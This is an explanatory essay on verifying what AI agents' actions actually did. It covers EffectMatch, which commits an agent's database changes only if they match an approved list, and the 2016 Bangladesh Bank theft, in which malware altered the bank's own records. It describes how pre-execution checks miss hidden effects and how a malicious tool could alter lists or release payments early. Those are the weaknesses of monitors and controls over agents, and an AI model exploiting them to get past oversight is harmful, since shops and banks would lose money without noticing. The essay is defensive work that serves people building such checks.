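Banks offer companies a service called positive pay, which makes the comparison before money leaves the account. The company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, with their numbers and amounts. The bank pays a presented cheque only if it matches the list, and otherwise asks the company what to do. A thief who changes a cheque from $42.00 to $420.00 therefore fails. Changing the name on the cheque may still work if the list leaves out names.

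A shop could do the same for refunds. The agent program would send its list of approved refunds to a gateway between the refund tool and the processor, by a route the tool couldn't alter. The gateway would pay each entry once and hold anything else. This would stop the extra and mismatched refunds in the example, but someone would have to check for unused entries to find the missing one.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar check for databases, called EffectMatch:

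1. The application lists the changes it approves. The agent can't write this list.
2. EffectMatch runs the agent's command in a database transaction and keeps the transaction open, so that it can still undo everything.
3. It collects all the changes in the tables it monitors, including any that triggers made.
4. If the changes match the list exactly, it makes them permanent. Otherwise it undoes them.
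5. It saves the result. Tasks that depend on the change can start only if the saved result is a match.

The last step keeps a false row from reaching the accounts program or another agent. In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and accepted all 36 runs without an injected fault. A simpler system, which undid changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results.

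Another of their tests shows why inspecting the call beforehand isn't enough. It used 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, but one action in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the information available before execution, so it couldn't tell the two apart. It let both through in eight pairs and held both back in the other 30.

On business tasks in a local simulator, EffectMatch added about 1 millisecond. On a PostgreSQL database, checking that every possible route for a change was either monitored or blocked added another 15 milliseconds. EffectMatch can also delay correct work. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved a correct change but before it had saved the result, and the dependent task didn't start in any run. EffectMatch can undo a change only where it controls the final save. With many outside services,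 it can only read the result afterwards and stop further work.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and tampered with the records its staff would have used to detect the theft. No AI agent was involved. The bank kept US dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it payment orders through Swift, a messaging network for banks. According to a US Department of Justice criminal complaint, the attackers took over the bank's Swift computers and sent authenticated orders that nobody at the bank had approved. White and Lee's *The Lazarus heist* counts 35 orders, worth $951 million.

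The bank had two local records of its Swift messages, a database and printed confirmations. BAE Systems (2016) analysed malware that it linked to the theft. The malware could delete chosen transfers from the database, change the amounts in balance reports and print altered confirmations, although the printer produced nothing on the day of the theft. The Justice Department's complaint also describes interference with both kinds of record.

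| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | The attackers send the orders in the evening, Dhaka time. |
| Friday 5 February | The weekend begins in Bangladesh. Staff find the printer tray empty and assume an ordinary fault. |
| Saturday 6 February | Staff print the messages manually and find questions from New York about 46 payment orders. They send a stop order by email and fax, but it is now the weekend in New York and nobody answers the phone. |
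| Monday 8 February | The bank's Swift connection works again, and it sends stop orders to the banks involved. It is a public holiday in the Philippines, where most of the stolen money has gone. |
| Tuesday 9 February | People withdraw more of the money from a bank in Manila, despite the stop orders. |

Most of these details come from a police complaint by one of the bank's managers, reported by Insurance Journal (2016). When staff searched their system for the 46 orders, they found no confirmation that money had left the account, as one would expect if the software had deleted the confirmations. The bank had a database and a paper record, but both depended on computers the attackers controlled. The New York Fed's questions were better evidence because they came from the bank that had received the orders, but they arrived through the same Swift connection and printer, so staff read them too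 late.

Other banks stopped most of the theft, partly by luck. Fortune (2016) reports that the New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked necessary information. The attackers sent them again, which may be why the staff found more than 35 orders. Dark Reading (2016) reports that the Fed then held 30 for a sanctions review. White and Lee explain that one address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a ship under sanctions.

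The remaining five orders were worth $101 million. One sent $20 million to a Sri Lankan charity but misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, two banks handling the transfer asked Bangladesh Bank about the order, and the money came back. The other four orders sent $81 million to Manila. When the bank there froze the accounts, only $68,305 remained.

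Swift (2016) responded with daily reports based on its own records of each bank's messages. It sends them through a separate channel, so a bank can still use them if attackers have altered its local records. CFO describes how a bank can compare these reports with its own list of intended transfers, which is a form of reconciliation.

Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Daily Validation Reports* explains that someone has to review the reports manually and that they give combined figures by currency, country and bank. Errors that cancel out could therefore stay hidden, as in the example of the 1,000 refunds. The reports also cover the previous day, so some of the money may already be impossible to recover by the time someone reads them.

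A shop would repeat Bangladesh Bank's mistake if it checked the day's refunds using a list from the refund tool itself. The tool might have copied the agent's decisions into the list, so the two would match even if the refunds paid were different.

### Buying time for the check

A check that finds an error after the effect is most useful if the shop can still reverse it:

| Effect | Can the shop reverse it? | What may remain |
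|---|---|---|
| A database row | Yes | Records and decisions based on the false row |
| A refund that the shop hasn't released | Yes | A delay for the customer |
| A settled bank transfer | Usually only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates | The loss, if the money has gone |
| A sent email | No, but the shop can send a correction | Whatever the recipient learned or did |

Reversing an effect doesn't reverse other people's reactions to it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier that starts work after receiving an offer that the sender later withdraws. A customer who reads that $420.00 is on its way might likewise spend it before the correction arrives.

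An agent program often lacks the information to determine which effects are reversible. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that only 3.1% had MCP's standard label for destructive tools. The standard labels also give developers no way to specify how to reverse or delay a tool's effect. The shop therefore has to decide for itself which actions need a delay.

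A holding period keeps an action from becoming final until the check is finished. The gateway or the destination has to enforce it, because a malicious tool could release a payment early. Someone also has to be available to act on the result. Bangladesh Bank's staff were suspicious by Saturday, but most of the people who could have helped were away until Monday or later.

Batch limits restrict how much the shop can lose before the next check. Suppose the shop pays its $50,000.00 of daily refunds in batches and spends five minutes reconciling each one before it releases the next:

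| Largest batch | Batches in a day | Total waiting time | Most the shop can lose before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 | 5 minutes | $50,000 |
| $2,500 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $2,500 |
| $500 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $500 |

With a $500 limit, the checks alone would take a full working day. The shop could save time by checking several batches at once, but that would put more money at risk.

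An automatic stop halts all further refunds when the check finds an error. If one correct refund in 1,000 looks wrong because the processor's record is late, the shop would halt refunds unnecessarily about once a day. An attacker could also trigger a stop by altering one small refund. The shop can limit the disruption by stopping only the tool that made the suspicious refund and letting employees handle urgent cases by another route.

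The shop can avoid some of these problems by holding the email to the customer until the read-back matches, which might take a few minutes. If the refund is wrong, the shop can then correct it before telling the customer it has gone through.
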